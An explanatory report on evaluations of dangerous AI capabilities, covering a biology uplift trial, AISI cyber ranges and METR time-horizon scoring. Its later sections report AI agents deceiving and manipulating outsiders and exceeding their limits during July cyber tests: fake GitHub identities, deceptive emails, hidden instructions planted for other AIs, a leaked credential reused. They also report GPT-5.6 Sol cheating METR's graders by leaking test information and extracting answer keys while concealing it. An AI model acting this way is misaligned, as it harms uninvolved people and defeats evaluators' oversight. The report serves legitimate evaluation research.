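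Originally, a request counted as correct if it included the right pieces, even if the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at which pieces each participant used in their last attempt.

| Stage, participants with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
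| Also used a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. On the original count, four of them had chosen badly and 44 had failed in the laboratory. On the new count, 31 of the 48, nearly two thirds, had a plan that could not have succeeded however skilled their laboratory work, and the other 17 failed with a workable plan.

A wrong choice in a notebook does not prove that a model recommended it. The transcripts show that models frequently gave incorrect advice, and the trial's researchers had also noticed wrong DNA sequences and materials in the models' answers. But some participants may have left out information that the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models responded poorly to low-quality prompts, a failure partly of the model and partly of the user. Both matter when estimating what novices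 can do with a model.

If 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, their success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%. They need the hedge because those 29 people were not a random sample. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench or quicker to learn from a failed attempt. Nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with the right pieces and method.

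The counting rule may also inflate the figure. Everyone who succeeded must have had a workable plan at the end, but someone who started with the right pieces, failed at the lab work and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as a planning failure. With only 29 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

If better advice had given the other 31 a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, or 25 in all, roughly doubling the success rate for cloning from 16% to 32%. If the 31 were all poor at laboratory work, better plans would have added nothing. These estimates assume that the advice affected only the plan, but a better model might also have helped people diagnose what went wrong at the bench.

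Rodriguez and colleagues then compared the 2025 models' advice with that of models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and were much less sensitive to poor prompts. In the main example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong pieces and the wrong method, and a 2026 model got both right. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. This seems reasonable, although no novice has yet used the improved advice in a laboratory. The table also covers only people who had models, so it doesn't show how many people without them chose the wrong pieces.

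### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics of biological risk from AI often argue that beginners cannot get the necessary tacit knowledge from written advice and need practice and mentors. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue instead that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The trial offers some support for each view.

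More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, although the researchers had expected novices to struggle without a mentor. The task was thought to be the clearest case of tacit knowledge because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. Videos and repeated practice were evidently enough for many of the novices. Cloning, which involved much more computer work, was harder. Over half of those who requested materials for it had an unworkable plan when they stopped.

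Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed. Only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. The researchers had also simplified some tasks and let people work on them separately, whereas an attacker would have to connect the steps. The trial therefore seems to refute the strong claim that novices cannot learn these skills without a teacher, but not the weaker claim that a long series of difficult steps stops most of them.

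In the UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing study, models multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7. In Active Site's trial, the odds ratio for the core sequence was 0.78. The first result looks much more alarming, but an odds ratio of 4.7 means that the success rate rose by a factor of less than 4.7. If 10% of people would succeed without models, 34% would succeed with them. If the starting rate is 50%, it would rise to 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

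Many participants with models failed the cloning task at the planning stage, which suggests that the contrast involves more than models helping people write a procedure but not carry it out. The kind of planning probably matters too. A protocol for a well-known technique can draw on many published descriptions, whereas the cloning task required a correct analysis of particular DNA sequences, which the 2025 models often got wrong. A protocol-writing study may therefore have tested what those models did best. The contrast could shrink as newer models improve at sequence analysis, and a new hands-on trial would test this.

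### Two proposals for better trials

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose a standard design for measuring what they call harmful capability uplift. They borrow much of their method from research on how people use computers. The design has at least three conditions: people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift is the difference between how people perform with and without the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people got as much out of it as it could provide.

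Active Site's trial had no model-only condition. A language model cannot do the physical lab work, but researchers could have given it the planning questions with complete information and recorded its answers. They would then have known during the trial whether the correct advice was available to participants. Rodriguez and colleagues had to work much of this out from transcripts more than a year later.

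Vaccaro and colleagues use the ratio as their main measure of uplift. They want researchers to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. They argue that the usual 80% is too low because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their example of a worrying effect is a ratio of five or more.

Active Site's trial was large enough to detect the fivefold increase in that example. Such an increase would raise 6.6% to 33%, and a trial with about 56 people per group would have a 95% chance of detecting it. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval is also well below a fivefold increase. To detect a doubling with the same probability, the trial would have needed about 530 people per group. Whether it was too small therefore depends on how much uplift one considers dangerous.

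The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold result in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that a fivefold effect is a late point to start worrying, and a developer might reasonably want to know about a threefold one.

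Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers use equivalence tests instead of treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, and they claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large. If the threshold were a doubling, Active Site's trial would fail the test, because its interval extends to 2.62.

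Their ratio divides by zero when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but in a trial it may only reflect chance. If 2% of novices can do a task unaided, a group of 76 will contain no successes about 22% of the time, and a single success in the other group would then trigger the warning. In such cases, it would be safer to use the difference in success rates with a confidence interval.

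To justify using proxy tasks, the proposal asks researchers to show that results on one task predict results on similar ones. It suggests that the prediction should explain at least a quarter of the variation in new data, which is a fairly lenient standard. Vaccaro and colleagues also hope to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers need not repeat a human trial for each model. Establishing that relationship would require many trials, and very few exist. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared access to an AI reasoning model with internet access alone among Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience, and warned that such studies can take months to plan and run.

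The second proposal covers planning, where trials are cheaper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for who counts as a non-expert, what the threat scenario must include and how much improvement counts as material. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, set both a minimum and a maximum level of education for participants in most of the four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Without such limits, studies may disagree on whether someone is a novice or a trained biologist.

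Their main addition is to distinguish generative uplift, the help a model gives someone writing a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, the help it gives someone improving a plan they already have. They measured both with three groups.

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans with a search engine | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Plans with a search engine | Does not take part |
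| C | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

Gupta and colleagues estimate generative uplift by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. They estimate revisionist uplift by comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans. Experts who do not know which group wrote a plan rate its accuracy and completeness, and estimate its chance of success. Measuring the two kinds of uplift separately is useful because the results could lead to different safeguards. A model that cannot produce a good plan for a beginner may still find the flaw in a plan someone else has written.

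The revisionist comparison has a serious weakness, though, because nobody revises a plan on the second day without the model. People usually improve a plan when they return to it, so some of the gain may come from the extra day. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would let researchers subtract that part of the gain.

Gupta and colleagues found that model-assisted plans in all four fields sometimes contained instructions that experts rated as equal to an expert's. But they confirmed material uplift over plans written with a search engine only in the radiological field. The experts rated written plans, and their estimates of a plan's chance of success may be far from what would happen if a novice tried it. Even for harmless tasks, fewer novices finished than Active Site had expected from its pilot work and its advisers' estimates.

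Neither proposal does much to reduce delay. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a randomised trial about every six months and says that a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. The best randomised evidence on laboratory work therefore concerns models more than a year old, and the reanalysis gives specific reasons to think newer ones would do better.

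GovAI also wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts. If 60% of experts can finish a task without a model, the ratio of success rates with and without the model cannot exceed 1.67, however good the model is. Researchers would have to set harder tasks or measure how much time and material the model saves.

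## Simulated networks for whole cyberattacks

Evaluators can simulate a cyberattack more completely than they can simulate dangerous laboratory work. Novices in a wet-lab trial have to make a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, but a model in a cyber test can attack a working imitation of a company's network, called a cyber range. A run takes hours or days and needs no volunteers. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for three ranges, named The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. The model works alone in all of them, so the results measure what it can do by itself, not how much it would help a human attacker.

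### From single puzzles to a chain of steps

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But each puzzle tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attack joins dozens of steps across many machines and may take human experts hours, days or weeks.

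Small failure rates matter a great deal in a long chain of steps. As in the invented four-step plan, the chances multiply, so a model that completes each of n independent steps with probability p completes the attack with probability pⁿ. With 32 steps, a model that is 95% reliable at each step completes the attack 19% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it 72% of the time. On a set of separate puzzles, the two models' scores would differ by four points, although the second is nearly four times as likely to complete the attack.

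Raising a puzzle score to the 32nd power, however, does not reliably estimate a model's chance of finishing a 32-step attack. For a score of 73%, the result is about one in 24,000, yet Mythos Preview finished such an attack in three of ten attempts. Most steps in an attack are presumably easier than an expert-level puzzle, and a model that fails at a step can often try again. But a puzzle specifies the target, while an attacker has to decide where to go next and keep track of what earlier steps revealed. A puzzle score can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack.

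Retrying has a surprisingly large effect. In an invented example, each attempt at a step succeeds 70% of the time, attempts are independent, and the model can tell when it has failed. The same skill can then produce very different results depending on how many times the model can retry.

| Attempts allowed per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | About 1 in 90,000 |
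| 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 77% |

A larger computing budget allows more attempts, but a security team that reacted to the first failure would prevent further attempts. The meaning of a completed run therefore depends on both the budget and the absence of defenders.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the results, describes the set-up and groups the steps into nine milestones, so a run that falls short still receives partial credit. The model works in a simple loop, with standard security-testing tools.

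Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report from May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Average steps | Cooling Tower, completed |
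|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Opus 4.6 never finished, but a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. The rise from three completed runs to six could also easily be due to chance. Counting the steps completed in each run gives evaluators more information than recording only whether the run finished.

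The averages also suggest that some steps are harder than others. If all steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first step the model could not pass, a model averaging 22 steps would finish about 46% of its runs, and one averaging 16 would finish about 22%. The models finished 30% and 0%. Some of the later steps may therefore stop most runs, although with so few attempts this is only weak evidence.

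How much partial progress matters depends on who is using the model. A model that stops at step 22 has not taken the data, so the attack has failed for someone who depends completely on the model. A skilled attacker might take over where the model got stuck and save most of the 20 hours. AISI's tests do not measure that kind of cooperation.

AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens for each run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. A model cannot hold that much text at once, so the software condenses the model's earlier work during the run. The average number of completed steps kept rising with the budget, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI expects it would do better with more tokens. The result of 3 in 10 is therefore a lower bound, since an attacker willing to pay can buy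 a larger budget.

The budget also complicates comparisons between models. AISI tested some older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, and it never gave the oldest ones more than 10 million. A low score for one of the oldest models may partly reflect its smaller budget. In a summary of later work, AISI says that raising compute limits changes both which tasks models can solve and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

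AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. AISI limited its claim to this because the range had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish it. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the attempt did not test its skill at attacking industrial systems.

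When a test covers a whole attack, a model that is stuck on an early step will score the same even if it gets better at the later ones. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It must have improved at whatever had stopped its predecessor, but the completed runs don't show whether it had also become better at the industrial part. Evaluators could find out by starting some runs at a later step.

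### Zero Energy

In both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI had arranged vulnerabilities into a route to the goal, so a model attacking either range was looking for a route that existed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results for a range without a planted route. AISI had tried to build a well-defended network and did not know whether anyone could break into it.

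Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security design. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines.

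The models started without login credentials. To succeed, they had to recover a stored form of the main administrator's password for the research section, which would give them control of its Windows systems. AISI told them the goal but gave no hints.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
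| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three models come from OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for each run of The Last Ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

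The prediction was far off. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved the much harder Zero Energy every time, came out only five months later. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says AISI had already been revising its forecasts upwards throughout the year. Other measures had also been rising quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the rise in cyber time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate).

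The models also formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI regards this behaviour as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. The behaviour is also better evidence of general skill than completing a planted route, where a model may succeed by recognising a familiar weakness.

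However, a range without a planted route is harder to score in detail. There is no list of 32 steps for measuring partial progress, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or hardly began when it failed. The range went from unsolved to saturated between one model and the next. Completed runs no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, so the only evidence that the newer model is better is that it was about 2.8 times as fast and cost about 60% less.

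### What twelve successes out of twelve support

A perfect record does not mean that a model always succeeds. Let p be GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy. If the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². To find the lowest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance at 5%:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The perfect record supports a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence, because a lower rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. To succeed that often on a chain of 32 equally hard steps, a model would need to complete each step at least 99.2% of the time, counting any retries.

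GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes support a rate above about 76%. AISI started a twelfth run, but an infrastructure problem cut it short. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem was unrelated to the model's performance, which is how reports of the test describe it. Counting the run as a failure would reduce the lower limit to about 66%, which would not change the overall conclusion.

The 78% figure applies only to this network. Twelve runs on one range provide very little evidence about how many other networks the model could break into. If Zero Energy is treated as a random draw from all networks with similar defences, the sample size is one. By the same calculation, one success out of one supports only the claim that the model could compromise more than 5% of those networks. AISI did not choose the network at random, so even that claim is not fully supported. Testing a second and third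 network would improve the estimate, but more runs on this one would not.

### Which way the caveats push

AISI published a long list of differences between Zero Energy and a real attack. Some of them suggest that the result overestimates what would happen outside the laboratory, and others that it underestimates it.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rate is much higher than an ordinary user should expect from the public versions, which have those safeguards on. The result needs no correction as a measure of capability, because it describes what someone could do after getting round the safeguards or obtaining a version without them.

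Endpoint protection ran automatically on the network, but no security team watched for alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. This pushes the estimate upwards, perhaps by a lot. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours and a typical GPT-6 Astra run almost two days, which would give a competent team time to notice the attacker and cut off access. Defenders would also limit the number of retries. It's hard to say how large the effect would be, because AISI told the models only what to obtain. A model told to stay hidden might work more slowly and set off fewer alarms.

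A mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur), AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", the usual term for a test that begins with the attacker already inside. The mistake inflates the estimated success rate for any attack that starts outside. For example, if a model could get past the outer machines only half the time, a success rate of 78% from the inside would become 39% for the whole attack.

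The error matters less for comparisons with earlier tests, because AISI's other ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, according to its July study of open-weight models. The error gave Zero Energy a similar starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same error and still failed, so the gap between it and the Astra models is probably real. The next version of the range will have better isolation and two starting positions, outside and inside the network, which should show how much the first stage matters.

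AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both gaps bias the estimate upwards for an organisation that uses all of its protections and installs updates promptly. The missing credential protection may be especially important, since the goal was a stored password. However, many organisations are months behind with their updates, and for them the missing updates were realistic.

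The goal was only to obtain an administrator's password, whereas most attackers would go on to steal data or disrupt a business. Leaving out these later steps also makes the measured rate too high, though probably not by much, because control of the administrator's account removes most of the remaining obstacles.

On the other hand, elicitation was limited. AISI says that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and it believes the models are more capable than the test showed. The success rate has almost no room to rise, so better elicitation would instead show up as faster and cheaper runs, or as success on harder networks. Better elicitation could matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it might turn some of that model's failures into successes and make the jump between models look smaller.

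The models also had no internet access, so unlike real attackers, they could not look anything up or download tools. This restriction makes the result too low.

It is less clear whether the remaining differences make the simulated network easier or harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely partly on cloud services. It also has no real users and no forgotten old systems. An attacker would need other skills for cloud services and would have more to search in a larger network. But careless users and old systems give attackers many of their opportunities, so the presence of users alone might make a real network of the same design easier to break into than the simulated one.

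Given these caveats, the 78% figure is probably too high for an outside attack on a hardened and closely monitored organisation. However, the test may have been harder than attacking a real network that is poorly maintained and unmonitored.

### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the result

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a similar distinction in the agency's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the result a significant step up in capability, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also said it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

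He was more worried about ordinary organisations. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The argument is that a model that can break into a well-defended network should be able to break into a badly defended one, which seems sound for networks that nobody monitors. It is less convincing for organisations that have weak systems but a good security team, because the test did not include such a team.

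Haigh did not estimate the size of the share, which the test cannot measure. He advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which does not require an exact figure. He told organisations to install security updates within hours instead of days, reduce what they expose to the internet, monitor continuously, and take old systems offline if they cannot maintain them. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but thought it had become more urgent.

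Part of the urgency comes from open-weight models, whose use developers cannot monitor. Haigh expected them to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they lag the frontier by four to six months. AISI's summary of its July study puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027.

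That forecast assumes a constant lag, an assumption AISI had warned against. AISI's comparison covered progress up to February 2026, and AISI said the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would also match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The jump to Astra came later still. Haigh's "during 2027" allows for a longer delay and is easier to defend than a particular month.

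### The price of a realistic test

Internet access would have made Zero Energy more realistic, but AISI had a strong reason to leave it out. In July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests in which agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) could use the live internet, as a real attacker would. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

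Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain software there. They also sent deceptive emails and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its rules. AISI worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

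OpenAI published an account of the two actions its model GPT-5.6 Sol took while looking for a way into the simulated network. In one, the model used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet as part of a failed attempt to break into the network. The model was still pursuing the goal that AISI had set, but it went outside the permitted area to do so.

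AISI's researchers tied the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of a credential left by another agent shows that even runs with different models could affect one another. The split of 17 to 2 cannot show how much more prone Mythos 5 is to such behaviour without the number of runs each model had. The incident does show that an agent with a legitimate test goal and a live connection may involve outsiders, and that AISI's precautions at the time did not prevent this.

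AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had made three changes it had promised to complete before restarting the riskiest tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. The NCSC supported the work, which AISI described as a first phase.

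The change to monitoring is perhaps the most useful of the three. Evaluators who read the record of a run afterwards can explain what went wrong, but monitoring during the run gives them a chance to stop an email before it reaches its recipient. The runs on Zero Energy had both protections, since the range was offline and AISI separately monitored the agents.

Simulation also lets evaluators study the misbehaviour itself. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target relies on. AISI found in a later analysis that Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the July incident. In a simulation, the software maintainers and their projects are imitations, so evaluators can let the agent continue and see how far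 it goes.

Many real intrusions begin with someone deceiving an employee or a supplier, which a closed range like Zero Energy does not test because it has no real users. The agents in July tried this kind of deception on the public internet, where AISI could not ethically let them continue to find out whether it would work. Evaluators could add simulated employees to a range, but the result would then depend on how easy the designers made them to deceive.

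An agent in a closed test environment can still learn where it is. In April 2026, AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in such an environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can do this may also recognise that a simulated company is a test, and might then attack it either more freely or less freely than it would attack a real one.

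## GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of irregular runs

An agent that recognises a test may also try to beat the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run on the same agent software. The model's score was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

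### How METR computes a time horizon

These scores are time horizons, measured by how long skilled humans take to do the work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. Failed human attempts do not affect the length. Excluding the very shortest tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

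METR then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log₂(h / t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, s, sets how quickly P falls as the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. The formula resembles the one from item response theory, except that it uses human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' own results.

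Take an illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% one. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the curve gives these values:

| Task length | Chance of success |
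|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Long attacks need each step to succeed far more often than 80% of the time, but METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

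A model can also be much more reliable on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

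The curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

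Long time horizons are hard to measure for different reasons. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The best models also solve so many of the long tasks that too few unsolved ones remain to show the limit of their ability. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

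### Three scores for one model

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
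|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. The resulting score measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules when it behaves as it normally does. It therefore reflects both ability and behaviour, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

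Discarding the runs is meant to estimate what the model can do when it doesn't cheat. This works if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Discarding would then remove many attempts that would otherwise have failed, making the score too high. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

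If cheating counts as success, the score reflects how often the model can pass by any means. But the hours no longer have their usual meaning, because the task lengths are based on people who did the work properly. A person who copied the answer to a 20-hour task might also finish in ten minutes.

METR normally makes six runs per task. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in two runs, fails honestly in one and cheats in three. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. METR's recent trend is roughly one doubling every four months, so the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the low estimate of 11.3 hours would put the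 model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the high estimate of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR called none of the three figures robust. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures are far above its 16-hour limit, and the 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on whether the reviewers caught every case of cheating. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced different figures. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That judgement is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

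### What an attacker could use

Cheating on a test helps an attacker only if the shortcut also exists outside the test. This weakens the argument that cheating should count as success because an attacker may not care how a model solves a task. GPT-5.6 Sol could extract the expected answer because METR's environment contained one, but a real target has no answer key. A faked success could even harm the attacker, who might rely on code that doesn't work. METR noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which would make such failures harder to notice.

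Other shortcuts would work as well in a real attack. A model that is meant to enter a system through one weakness but uses another that the designers overlooked has still broken in. AISI accepted such a route on its Zero Energy range, where a router mistake let the models skip the outer defences. Finding bugs in a test environment also takes some of the same skills as finding them in a real target, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is some evidence of cyber ability, though weak.

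When assessing misuse, evaluators would therefore do better to judge each run separately than to apply one rule to all of them. If the shortcut would have produced the harmful result outside the test, the run should count as a success. If it only fooled the grader, the evaluators should close the loophole and run the task again. Scoring the run as a failure would not show whether the model could do the work, and a determined user could check the output and have the model try again.

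Without those repeat runs, 11.3 hours is the easiest of the three figures to defend. If METR detected nearly all the cheating, it probably understates what a persistent user could get from the model. The discarded-run estimate is closer in principle to what a misuse evaluator wants to measure, but its interval is too wide to support a decision.

### Other runs that do not fit the scoring

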